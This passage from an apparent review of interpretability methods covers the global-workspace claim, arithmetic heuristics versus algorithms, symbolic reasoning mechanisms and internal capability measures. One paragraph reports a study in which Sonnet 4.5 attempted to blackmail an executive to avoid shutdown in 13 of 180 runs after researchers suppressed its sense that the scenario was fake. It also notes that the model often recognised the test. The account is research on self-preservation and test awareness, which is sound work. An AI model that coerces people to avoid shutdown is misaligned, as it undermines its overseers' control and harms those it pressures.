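Hu and colleagues set out the steps between reading a variable and explaining a computation. A researcher has to show that the information is present, that later parts of the model use it, and what the component carrying it does. The researcher then has to find how the components depend on one another and, finally, test which parts of the explanation hold in other conditions or models. The choice of measurement affects every step, and a later result may show that the researcher had been studying the wrong kind of unit.

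An intervention that changes a behavior feels like an explanation, so it is easy to skip the step from showing that a component is used to showing what role it plays. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. Briefly silencing one region of the finch's brain stops its song at once, but permanently destroying the region disrupts the song only temporarily. The sudden silencing apparently disturbed downstream regions that could function without the silenced one.

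Combining interventions can sometimes settle the question. In mice preparing to move, activity in both hemispheres of a motor area predicts the movement. When Li and colleagues briefly silenced one hemisphere, its activity soon returned to the pattern for the planned movement. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover by the end of the delay before the movement. Each hemisphere could therefore maintain the plan on its own and restore it in the other.

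A probe can find a truth direction in a model's internal activity, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that direction. Researchers can test this by changing the direction and seeing whether the model's answers change. Even if they do, the direction might represent which answer the model is about to give rather than whether a statement is true. Telling these apart requires a case where they differ, such as when a model follows an instruction to lie.

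### The global workspace claim

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) makes an ambitious claim about a model's internal activity and, unusually, goes through most of these steps. It borrows from *global workspace theory*, a theory of how people become conscious of things. According to this theory, the brain runs many specialized processes in parallel without awareness, and a piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many of those processes can read. "Conscious" here means only that the person can report the information and reason with it. The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences.

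Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, measures which words an activation tends to make the model say, now or later in the text. For each layer ℓ, they calculate

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

where h(ℓ, t) is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and t′ is the same position or a later one. The derivative gives the change in the final layer that would follow from a tiny change at layer ℓ. Averaging over a thousand prompts removes effects peculiar to one context. The result gives each word in the model's vocabulary its own direction at each layer. Combinations of a few of these directions (usually no more than 25) make up what the paper calls the *J-space*, which accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

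The lens often shows words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in its middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "spider" direction for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, swapping the unstated intermediate answer produced the matching new final answer 70% of the time.

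Other directions might have worked just as well. To check, Gurnee and colleagues found the model's representation of each concept without using the lens, then split it into the part inside the J-space and the much larger part outside. They swapped each part separately, and in a further test swapped the outside part while holding the relevant J-space values fixed.

| Task | Inside part exchanged | Outside part exchanged | Outside part exchanged, J-space fixed |
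|---|---|---|---|
| Name the item you thought of | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Answer a two-step question | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The first row shows how often the new item was among the model's five most likely answers, and the second shows how often the new answer ranked first. The inside part held only 6 to 7% of the variation in the first task and roughly 10 to 15% in the second, so its size doesn't explain its larger effect. Most of the outside part's small effect went through the J-space.

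Another experiment shows that a model can represent a variable in several tasks but use it in only some of them. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was about equally readable in every task, but the replacement changed only the answers that required naming the language or reasoning from it. A researcher with a probe would have found the variable in every task and might have concluded that the model used it in all of them.

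Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to say. Performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions hardly changed. Accuracy on two-step questions fell close to zero under the heaviest version of the intervention, and performance on translation and summarization fell below that of an intact smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Accuracy on arithmetic word problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, as one would expect if writing them out served the same function as the J-space.

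### How selective the evidence for a workspace is

These interventions are strong evidence that the J-space carries intermediate results that the model uses. Calling it a "global workspace" is a stronger claim, and the argument for it is a reverse inference. A system with a workspace should have a limited number of contents that it can report and that many processes can read. The J-space has these properties, so it is inferred to be a workspace. As with Broca's area, the strength of the argument depends on how often a system without a workspace would also have these properties.

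Some of the properties follow partly from the method. The lens selects directions by their effect on the model's words, so Gurnee and colleagues expected a link with verbal report from the start. Later layers are also likely to amplify a direction that has a steady effect across a thousand contexts. The paper reports that later layers amplify the selected directions roughly ten times as much as random ones, and part of that difference may come from how the directions were chosen.

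The distinction between flexible and automatic tasks is also loose. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't need the J-space, but that would make the finding that automatic tasks bypass the J-space true by definition. They acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need it. Replacing one concept with another across 16 questions, such as a country's capital or language, gave the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. The failures clustered where the original concept was weak in the lens. The model may have represented those concepts in a form that no single word captures, or it may have computed the answer elsewhere.

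The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory's neural version, responded in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They call the finding a landmark but list several differences from the brain. The brain sustains the contents of its workspace through loops of activity, while a transformer passes information forward through its layers once for each token. The brain's workspace probably has its own kinds of neuron, while the J-space shares its units with everything else. They also consider an estimate of 25 active concepts high, since people hold three or four things in mind. Later tests with lists of unrelated words put the number closer to six in total, and one or two in any layer.

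Their main request was for evidence of *ignition*, the sudden all-or-nothing entry of a stimulus into awareness. They had discussed the work with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic while it was in progress, and the final paper includes a relevant test. Gurnee and colleagues blended the input for two countries in varying proportions. In the early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the model, it represented one country or the other, with an abrupt switch between them.

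This is what ignition would look like, but the whole activation changed abruptly, not only the part in the J-space. The change in the J-space part became sharp only somewhat sooner. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work by Janiak and colleagues that found similar sharp boundaries in middle layers. If transformers generally behave this way, the result does little to distinguish a workspace from other arrangements.

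Machery's question is whether the evidence favors a workspace over a particular rival. One rival is working memory, named in the title of izaktait's *Working Memory or Global Workspace*. Working memory, as a temporary store, would also have limited contents that a model could report and use in a later step. Competition would be a better test, because in workspace theory a thought that enters the workspace keeps others out. So far, asking the model to hold a concept in mind while doing arithmetic has lowered its performance only moderately. There is also little independent evidence. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, but the main results come from one company's models.

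### Whether behavior has to ground the labels

Many studies assign mental terms by choosing a candidate representation, listing what a belief or an intention is supposed to do, and checking whether the representation does it. Friedman and Duede argue that such checks can't rule out close alternatives. For example, a defense lawyer may act on the assumption that her client is innocent without believing it. Philosophers call this attitude *acceptance*. Like a belief, it guides what she does and fits with her other assumptions, but it changes with the practical stakes, while a belief should change only with the evidence. A probe trained on true and false sentences can't distinguish acceptance from belief, because that requires observing the system when the stakes and the evidence vary separately.

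They draw on an argument that Krakauer and colleagues made about neuroscience in 2017. When weakly electric fish meet, they adjust their electric fields to avoid jamming each other's sense of the surroundings. Researchers had studied this response by applying signals across the fish's whole body. They learned only after observing the fish hunt that such wide signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produce narrow ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they had missed in the earlier experiments.

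For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the prompt, the available tools and the preceding conversation, and using *severe* tests, which a model without the capability would almost certainly fail. They cite Geng and colleagues, who asked models for their views on moral and political questions and then had them debate or read about the topic. The models' stated views and later choices both shifted. The shift matters to anyone who relies on a model through a long conversation, and Friedman and Duede point out that researchers can report it without deciding whether the model believes anything. They don't want researchers to stop looking inside models, but they deny that this is the largest part of the work.

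The best reply is that behavior is also compatible with more than one explanation. Millière and Buckner stress that two systems can give the same answers by different means. The problem gets worse if a model can recognize a test, a possibility Friedman and Duede mention themselves. Testing the model in more situations doesn't help if it recognizes them all as tests.

Gurnee and colleagues placed Sonnet 4.5 in an invented scenario where it could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. As the model read the emails, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 13 of 180 after the researchers removed the directions for those words and similar ones. The removal may have disturbed other processing too, and the model still refused in the other 167 runs, often on ethical grounds. In 71% of the original runs, the model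 wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test, so its awareness was often visible without the lens. But its refusals alone did not show that it would sometimes attempt blackmail without that awareness.

Friedman and Duede are still right about where the labels come from. The lens can show "fake" only because it is built from the model's tendency to say that word in other contexts, so this internal evidence already rests on behavior. Their example of the lawyer suggests a way to combine internal and behavioral evidence. Researchers could take a truth direction that still works on negated statements and measure how its reading changes when they vary the stakes described in the prompt, and then when they vary the evidence. If the reading changed with the evidence but not with the stakes, that would support calling the internal state a belief, whereas a reading that changed with the stakes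 would be closer to the lawyer's attitude toward her client.

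## Whether heuristic mechanisms debunk attributions of reasoning

Just as the lawyer can seem to believe in her client's innocence, a model that gets its sums right can seem to reason when it is using shortcuts. A skeptic who found such shortcuts inside a model could argue as follows:

1. A model reasons about a kind of problem only if it has a general procedure for that kind of problem.
2. The mechanism behind the model's correct answers is a collection of narrow rules, each of which covers a limited set of cases.
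3. A collection of narrow rules is not a general procedure.
4. So the model does not reason about that kind of problem, however many correct answers it gives.

Philosophers call this a debunking argument, because it explains why people credit the model with reasoning without assuming that they are right.

A more familiar objection is based on how language models produce text. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that a model generates likely continuations from patterns in its training data, and that its explanations resemble human inference because people wrote the texts it learned from. On their view, a model asked who first walked on the Moon gives the most common continuation. This objection is close to Millière and Buckner's Re-description Fallacy, because a model that predicts tokens could add by a general method or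 by many shortcuts. The argument from narrow rules avoids this mistake as long as its second premise rests on evidence about how the parts of a particular model work.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for this kind of evidence in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. They gave the models bare problems such as "226 − 68 =", using the four basic operations and numbers from 0 to 300.

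Activation patching in Llama3-8B showed that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where feedforward layers in the second half of the network produce the answer. This circuit reproduced 96% of the model's performance on problems the model solves. That share stayed high with only about 200 neurons, or 1.5%, in each of these feedforward layers.

Most of these neurons responded to a recognizable pattern in the numbers. One became active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded when the answer contained a certain digit, when a number left a certain remainder after division, or when the two numbers were equal. For each operation, Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons with at least one such pattern. They counted a match when at least 60% of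 the problems that most affected the neuron fit the pattern.

No single rule gives the answer, but several rules can. In this simplified example, each of three rules adds one point to every number that fits it:

| Rule for 226 − 68 | 152 | 158 | 168 | 178 | 188 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer ends in 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
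| Total | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Only 158 fits all three. A neuron can detect that the answer to 226 − 68 ends in 8 before the model has the full answer, because the last digits of 226 and 68 determine its last digit.

To test whether the neurons matter, Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons that followed a given rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on problems that the rule covers, and by less on other problems. For each problem, they then removed neurons for several rules that applied to it, which lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorized answers.

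This is good evidence that the neurons help cause the answers, but the evidence that the rules describe those neurons correctly is weaker. Nikankin and colleagues listed the rules by inspecting activation patterns, and they acknowledge that this may have imposed human categories on the model. Neurons that look like a bag of separate rules could also be the observed part of a more orderly mechanism.

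### Addition on a clock

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and reported a more orderly mechanism.

When they ran GPT-J on a range of numbers, parts of its activations repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, and another part rose steadily with the size of the number. They added a period of 100 and described the representation of a number a as

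helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)]

with a cosine and a sine for each T in 2, 5, 10 and 100. C is a matrix that they fitted to the model, and it converts these nine values into an activation. Each period works like a dial with that many marks. On the dial with ten marks, 47 points to 7 and 38 points to 8. Turning the hand 8 marks on from 7 leaves it at 5, the last digit of 85. Turning the other dials in the same way gives the rest of the answer, except that 85 and 185 look the same on every dial. The part that rises steadily can tell those two apart.

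To check that GPT-J uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a sum and replaced the activation for the first number with their fitted helix for a different number. This raised the logit of the answer to the new sum by up to 7.2. Substituting the model's real activation for that number raised it by up to 8.3, and substituting a fitted polynomial raised it by only 3.1.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the steps in GPT-J. Attention heads in its middle layers bring the two helices to the last position, feedforward layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers convert that helix into an answer. But they could not find how the network turns two helices into one. They suspect it uses trigonometric identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b. That step would make the procedure an algorithm for addition, so the evidence for the clock is weakest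 at the step that matters most to the debate. They also allow that the clock could be one of several methods the models use.

### Why the arithmetic studies disagree

Kantamneni and Tegmark present their account as an alternative to the bag of heuristics, but the two studies differ in ways that could explain much of the disagreement:

| | Nikankin and colleagues | Kantamneni and Tegmark |
|---|---|---|
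| Numbers | 0 to 300 | 0 to 99 |
| Operations | All four | Mainly addition |
| Prompt | The bare problem | The problem with instructions |
| GPT-J's accuracy on addition | 23% | 80.5% |
| Starting point | What single neurons respond to | How the model represents numbers |

GPT-J could barely add under one set of conditions but added fairly well under the other. The range of numbers may itself matter, because Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's representation of numbers changes sharply at 100. A model could have an orderly method for two-digit numbers and a messier one for larger numbers.

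Whether a mechanism looks like a bag of heuristics can also depend on the level at which it is described. If a model represents the sum as positions on dials, a neuron that reads the dial with five marks would respond to every sum that leaves a certain remainder when divided by 5. Anyone who looked only at that neuron would classify it as a narrow rule about remainders. Some of the rules in the bag may therefore be readings from a clock. This can't explain all of them, because some concern remainders on division by 7 or 13, which none of the four dials would give directly.

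A third study found something in between. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the answer, while another worked out from the 6 and the 9 that it must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the textbook explanation, which the model probably learned from texts that teach addition. So its statement is poor evidence that it has a general procedure, but the mismatch between the statement and the mechanism doesn't show that it lacks one.

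Together, the two paths form a sound method. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than five leaves only one candidate. The method works whenever the estimate is that close. This counts against the third premise of the debunking argument, because parts that are each too crude to add can still form a procedure that adds correctly over a wide range.

### A mechanism for abstract rules

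Other researchers have found mechanisms that look much more like general procedures. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama3-70B short patterns of random words. In an ABA pattern the third word repeats the first, and in an ABB pattern it repeats the second. After "lamp river lamp" and "stone cloud stone", the correct completion of "fork piano" is "fork". Because the words are random, associations between them don't help. Llama3-70B got 95% right after two examples.

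Yang and colleagues describe three groups of attention heads that solve the task in sequence:

- *Symbol abstraction heads*, in early layers, compare the third word of each example with the first two, and represent it by its role, A or B.
- *Symbolic induction heads*, in middle layers, use the roles in the earlier examples to predict the role that comes next.
- *Retrieval heads*, in late layers, find the word that has this role in the unfinished example.

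To separate roles from words, Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts such as "lamp river lamp", which follows the rule ABA, and "river lamp lamp", which follows ABB. Both end in "lamp", but it plays the part of A in the first and B in the second. If copying a head's output from one prompt to the other switches the model's answer to the other rule, the head must carry the role. Removing the heads that scored highest on such tests quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. When they instead removed the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all the heads in the model to get this effect.

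Most of the symbolic induction heads were not ordinary induction heads, since the scores for the two types had a correlation of only 0.13. The symbolic induction score had a correlation of 0.82 with the function vector score, which identifies heads that carry task information in few-shot prompts. Those heads may therefore do more than retrieve skills the model already has, because here they help apply a rule to unrelated words.

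The study covers only two rules, and the researchers selected the heads using 20 prompts, then removed them and tested the model on another 20. It shows that narrow rules don't account for everything a language model does with a pattern, but it can't show that the same model adds by a general method.

Yang and colleagues also found that the roles were not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the first two groups of heads retained some information about which word filled the role. They suggest that this may explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others, even when the logical form is the same.

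### Logic as a by-product

The most direct support for the skeptic comes from a case where the narrow rules have nothing to do with the task. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, imagine a model that contains only two circuits. One is the circuit for indirect objects, which outputs whichever name isn't repeated. The other is an induction head, which continues a sequence that has appeared before. Consider these two prompts:

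- If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,
- If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner. Therefore,

In the first prompt, "Ann" occurs twice, so the first circuit gives "Sam" and the second continues with "made dinner", which is a valid conclusion. In the second prompt, the same two circuits give "Ann had lunch", which doesn't follow, since Sam might have made dinner for some other reason. Logicians call this mistake *affirming the consequent*. The model would produce the valid and the invalid conclusion in the same way.

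Chan and colleagues then tested 13 real models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. They wrote 7,600 prompts of the first kind and a matching prompt of the second kind for each. Most of the models gave the predicted conclusion for nearly all the prompts of both kinds. A few gave it less often, mainly because they garbled it, for example by writing that Ann "had dinner". The experiment shows that the models behave as the two circuits would, but it looked only at outputs, and some other mechanism that ignores validity could produce the same results.

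All 13 were *base models*, which developers have trained only to continue text and not yet to follow instructions. Chan and colleagues argue that a base model's wrong conclusions aren't failures of reasoning, because nothing in its training makes it aim at correct answers. A textbook may print a wrong answer to explain the mistake, and a base model that continues a question with a wrong answer may be imitating such a text. Harding and Sharadin would say that such a model isn't trying to answer correctly.

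Chan and colleagues conclude that researchers can't assume that findings about the mistakes or mechanisms of base models hold for models trained to follow instructions. This limits what their own experiment can show. It also limits the evidence from arithmetic, since Nikankin and colleagues deliberately used base models. Further training might leave a base model's circuits in place and add others that check the conclusion, and researchers could find out only by examining the trained model.

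### How general a procedure has to be

The first premise sets a standard that people often fail to meet. Most adults know that 6 plus 7 is 13 without working it out, and they estimate a restaurant bill before they add it up. In 1968 the psychologist Peter Wason showed people cards with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and asked which cards they needed to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Most people chose the vowel and the even number, and overlooked the odd number, which would break the rule if it had a vowel on its back. People do much better when the rule concerns something familiar, such as the legal drinking age. Yang and colleagues suggest that the human brain may also process symbols only approximately.

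If reliance on such shortcuts ruled out reasoning, people would rarely reason. A skeptic can answer that people also have general methods. An adult who doesn't remember 68 plus 57 can add it on paper, and someone who gets Wason's problem wrong can usually follow an explanation of the mistake. But then the first premise should require only that a general procedure be available, and finding a shortcut doesn't show that the model lacks one.

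Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, reject the choice between reasoning and mimicry. They distinguish three tiers of understanding:

- In *conceptual understanding*, a model connects different descriptions of the same thing, so that "the orange bridge in San Francisco" and a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge activate the same feature.
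- In *state-of-the-world understanding*, it connects such concepts into facts, and can keep track of facts that change.
- In *principled understanding*, it replaces a mass of memorized facts with a compact circuit that produces them all.

They hold that higher tiers coexist with shallow heuristics in the same model, so the useful question is which mechanisms handle a given task. On this view, we can infer little about how Llama handles ABA patterns from how it does subtraction, and vice versa. Their position fits the evidence better than a single verdict on whether models reason. But it doesn't settle which mechanism determines the answer when a heuristic and a general circuit would give different ones, which users need to know before they can trust a model on an unusual problem.

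One of their examples also weakens the link between heuristics and failure. Researchers trained Othello-GPT, a small model, on the move lists of Othello, a board game in which a move can flip several of the opponent's pieces. Although the model was never shown a board, probes could read the state of all 64 squares from its activations, and when researchers altered the represented board, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered one. It also continued to choose legal moves in games that began with an opening withheld from training.

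Nikankin and colleagues cite a separate analysis that found that Othello-GPT works out the board with many heuristics. If both findings are right, a bag of heuristics can accurately track a changing situation, even in unfamiliar games. A finite set of rules can cover Othello because its board is fixed, but no finite list of such rules covers every sum.

### Predicting failure outside the familiar range

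A skeptic and a defender of the claim that a model reasons can make the same predictions about every problem that resembles the training data. Their predictions should differ on other problems, because a collection of narrow rules should fail where none of the rules apply, while a general procedure should keep working. Evidence about the model's internals can show where the rules stop applying, as it can for Kripke's device that returns 5 for larger numbers. To support a debunking claim, researchers should use the mechanism to predict which problems the model will get wrong before testing it on them.

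Li and Webb (2026) came close to this design in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* They trained small transformers from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns. In some training sets, half of the tokens appeared only in role A and the other half only in role B, so a network could succeed by memorizing which tokens belong to which role. Networks trained on these sets almost perfectly solved new problems of the same kind. Li and Webb then swapped the two sets of tokens, which doesn't change the rule but makes any memorized associations misleading.

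Networks with a 100-token vocabulary failed on the swapped problems if every token had only one role in their training data. Networks with much larger vocabularies passed, apparently because memorizing each token's role was no longer the easier solution. Ordinary test scores would not have distinguished the two groups.

Li and Webb also looked for the difference inside the networks. They changed the internal representation of a role from A to B and recorded how often the network switched to the answer that the other rule would give. With 100 tokens and no fixed roles, networks trained on two rules switched in 5% of cases and networks trained on ten switched in 95%, although both kinds had solved the ordinary problems. When they continued training the networks with small vocabularies long after their scores had leveled off, the rate rose sharply. Further training may therefore replace a shortcut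 with a rule, so a debunking finding can go out of date.

The experiment by Chan and colleagues also partly passes the test, since the two circuits predicted which invalid conclusions the models would draw. The bag of heuristics does less well. Nikankin and colleagues expected Llama3-8B to fail on problems to which too few of its rules applied. But when they compared 50 problems it got right with 50 it got wrong, the wrong ones had more applicable neurons on average. On those problems, the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. This explains the errors after the fact but gives little basis for predicting them.

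The two-path account of Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition suggests that, if the model's estimates get worse as numbers grow, its wrong answers should have the right last digit and be too high or too low by a multiple of ten. Someone who forgets to carry from the ones column also gets answers that are off by ten, but always too low and only in sums that need carrying. A list of the model's mistakes would help show which account is right without further study of its internals.

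The test also has to be fair. Most people can't multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, but they know a general procedure for multiplication and can use it on paper. Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark studied answers that the model gives as a single token. If a model fails on long sums under those conditions but succeeds when it writes out the steps, it resembles the person without paper. A failure that persists when the model can write out the steps is better evidence for the skeptic. McCoy and colleagues found such a failure in o1, which still decoded probable messages much more accurately than improbable ones.

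### Small models and frontier systems

Researchers have run these tests on models that are small or old by current standards. The networks that Li and Webb trained have fewer than 100 million parameters. The evidence for the clock comes from models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest models in the arithmetic and symbol studies have 70 billion. The most detailed evidence for the clock comes from GPT-J, which got one sum in five wrong even when both numbers had at most two digits.

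OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra works on a very different kind of problem. According to the technology outlet QbitAI, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), it scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a benchmark of advanced mathematics problems. None of the studies above examined a system like this, so findings about GPT-J's neurons don't show that Astra runs on a bag of heuristics. The score doesn't reveal Astra's mechanism either, but it makes the second premise harder to defend, because a skeptic who attributes the score to narrow rules has to explain how they could combine to solve nearly all of those problems.

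The evidence on smaller models gives no clear trend to extrapolate. Removing the heuristic neurons hurt accuracy more in Llama3-70B than in GPT-J or Pythia, which Nikankin and colleagues take as a sign that the larger model has a better-developed bag of heuristics. But more varied training data moved Li and Webb's networks from shortcuts to rules. Frontier developers increase both the size of their models and the variety of their training data, so these results alone can't show which kind of mechanism the largest systems contain.

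## Measuring a capability from internal signatures

Test scores can be missing or misleading, for example because a model refuses the questions or was trained on the answers. Developers may also want to know what a partly trained model is about to learn, before tests can show it. In these cases, researchers could try to measure the capability from an *internal signature*, a quantity inside the model that rises and falls with the capability.

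### Clock arithmetic before the scores move

The clearest success concerns the small transformer that learned clock arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 plus 50 makes 37, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon got those sums right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

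Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm from the finished network. It represents each number as an angle at five different speeds of rotation. It then uses trigonometric identities to add the angles for the two numbers, and scores each possible answer c by roughly

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113), summed over k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

Every term equals 1 when c is correct, but a single term barely separates the correct answer from some wrong ones. For 100 plus 50, the term with k = 14 equals 0.998 for the wrong answer 29. With all five terms weighted equally, the sum is about 1.4 for 29 and 5 for the correct answer, 37.

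Removing any of these five frequencies from the network's output raised its loss considerably. Removing everything else lowered the loss, which was already tiny, by 70%. Nanda and colleagues turned these two ablations into measures that they could apply to saved copies of the network from earlier in training:

- **Restricted loss** is the network's loss when its output keeps only the five frequencies. It is low if the general method works by itself.
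- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training sums when the output keeps everything except the five frequencies. It is low if the network can rely on memorized answers.

| Passes through the data | Loss on new sums | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | High | Rises | Starts to fall |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

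Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the ordinary scores hardly changed, but the network came to depend on the five frequencies even for sums it had memorized. The training procedure penalized large weights, and the general method needs smaller weights than memorization does. Training therefore removed the memorized solution once the general one was in place, and accuracy on new sums jumped only after that.

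Few capabilities are this easy to measure. Clock arithmetic has an exact definition and a short list of cases, and one circuit solves them all. The two losses also rely on hindsight, because Nanda and colleagues had to know which frequencies the finished network would use. Nothing in the algorithm favors frequency 14 over 15, so another network might use a different set. Nanda and colleagues describe their measures as specific to small networks on one task, and say they have no general way to predict when such a jump will happen.

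### Forecasting when copying will appear

Sharkey and colleagues list predicting the abilities that arise during training among the open problems in interpretability. Howe (2026) attempted this for induction heads in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, using the previous-token head as the early sign. An ordinary induction head needs a previous-token head to work.

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on the same artificial language, changing only the random seed. The warning sign was a first-layer head that scored at least 0.10 for attending to the previous token. Howe counted a network as having learned to copy once repetition improved its predictions by 2 nats, which makes the right token roughly seven times as probable.

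The networks learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarms came in almost the same order as the learning, with a rank correlation of 0.977, and the typical alarm came 975 steps early. A rule based on training loss ranked the networks equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice. Howe then applied the alarm rule to new networks without changing it, predicting that copying would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. The prediction was right for all 10 networks with a wider design and sparser repetition, and for 9 of 10 trained on a different language.

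A useful alarm must also not go off in networks that never learn to copy. Howe trained some networks on text without repetition and gave others only one layer, and the alarm went off in none of them. But in another language, attending to the previous token improved predictions whether or not the text repeated, and the alarm went off in all 10 networks that Howe had prevented from learning to copy.

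Requiring an early rise in copying as well as the alarm eliminated these errors, but it made the forecast depend partly on behavior again. Zero false alarms in 10 networks is still statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 26%.

The fixed delay failed too, because halving the learning rate, which sets the size of each training adjustment, more than doubled the delay. Howe instead predicted that copying would appear at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm, so an alarm at step 5,000 would mean copying at about step 5,950. This rule held for all five networks in a further test.

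In the public Pythia models, the previous-token head also formed before copying appeared. But all five versions that Howe examined learned to copy at the same point in training, so we can't tell from them whether the method distinguishes one training run from another. The evidence that it does comes from one author's work on very small networks, and concerns an ability whose mechanism researchers already knew.

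### What the prefix-matching score misses

Howe's forecasts concern copying, which is only part of in-context learning. To measure the whole capability from a model's internals, a researcher might use the prefix-matching score, which is high when an attention head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. The score takes little compute, needs no test questions and applies to any transformer.

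The score cannot be used to compare models because it already reaches its ceiling in small ones. Howe reports a top score of 0.93 in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, about as high as the scores of the two heads that Olsson and colleagues examined in a model with 13 billion. Models of such different sizes differ greatly in what they can do with a few examples.

The prefix-matching score could also fall while few-shot learning improved, if enough heads changed roles. Yin and Steinhardt saw some heads lose their high induction scores as they became function vector heads, which matter more for few-shot accuracy in larger models. In the smallest Pythia model, the top score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 late in training. From the score alone, a researcher couldn't tell whether the model had lost an ability or was using other heads for it.

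A score for function vector heads would follow few-shot learning more closely. But researchers calculate it from a head's effect on few-shot answers, so it can't replace a few-shot test that is missing or unreliable.

### Answers a model never gives

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models contain more than their answers reveal. It compares what Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B express about a fact with what a probe can read from their activations. For each of about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers. Another language model graded the answers, and the researchers added the true one if it was missing.

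They defined knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

K = pairs ranked correctly ÷ all pairs

The score could be *external*, such as the probability of generating the answer or the probability that the model labels the answer correct when asked. It could also be *internal*, from a linear probe trained to recognize correct answers. Both kinds use the same formula, so the results are directly comparable.

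One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Two of Gemma's six candidate answers were correct ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses"), which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Ranking the answers by Gemma's probability of generating them gave a K of 3/8. Asking the model to judge each answer gave 5/8, and the probe gave 8/8.

The probe measured more knowledge than any external score did, for every model and type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. The share falls to 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave the true answer a probability below 1%.

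Recognizing answers that the model finds likely can't explain the probe's success on the 9%, since those answers were very unlikely. A probe that relied on likelihood would have tended to score them low, because the correct examples in its training data were the model's first choices. It is harder to dismiss the possibility that the probe learned something about how the dataset writes names. Gekhman and colleagues trained it only on correct answers that matched the dataset's wording, and the true answers they added had the same wording. Adding wrong names from the same dataset would test this.

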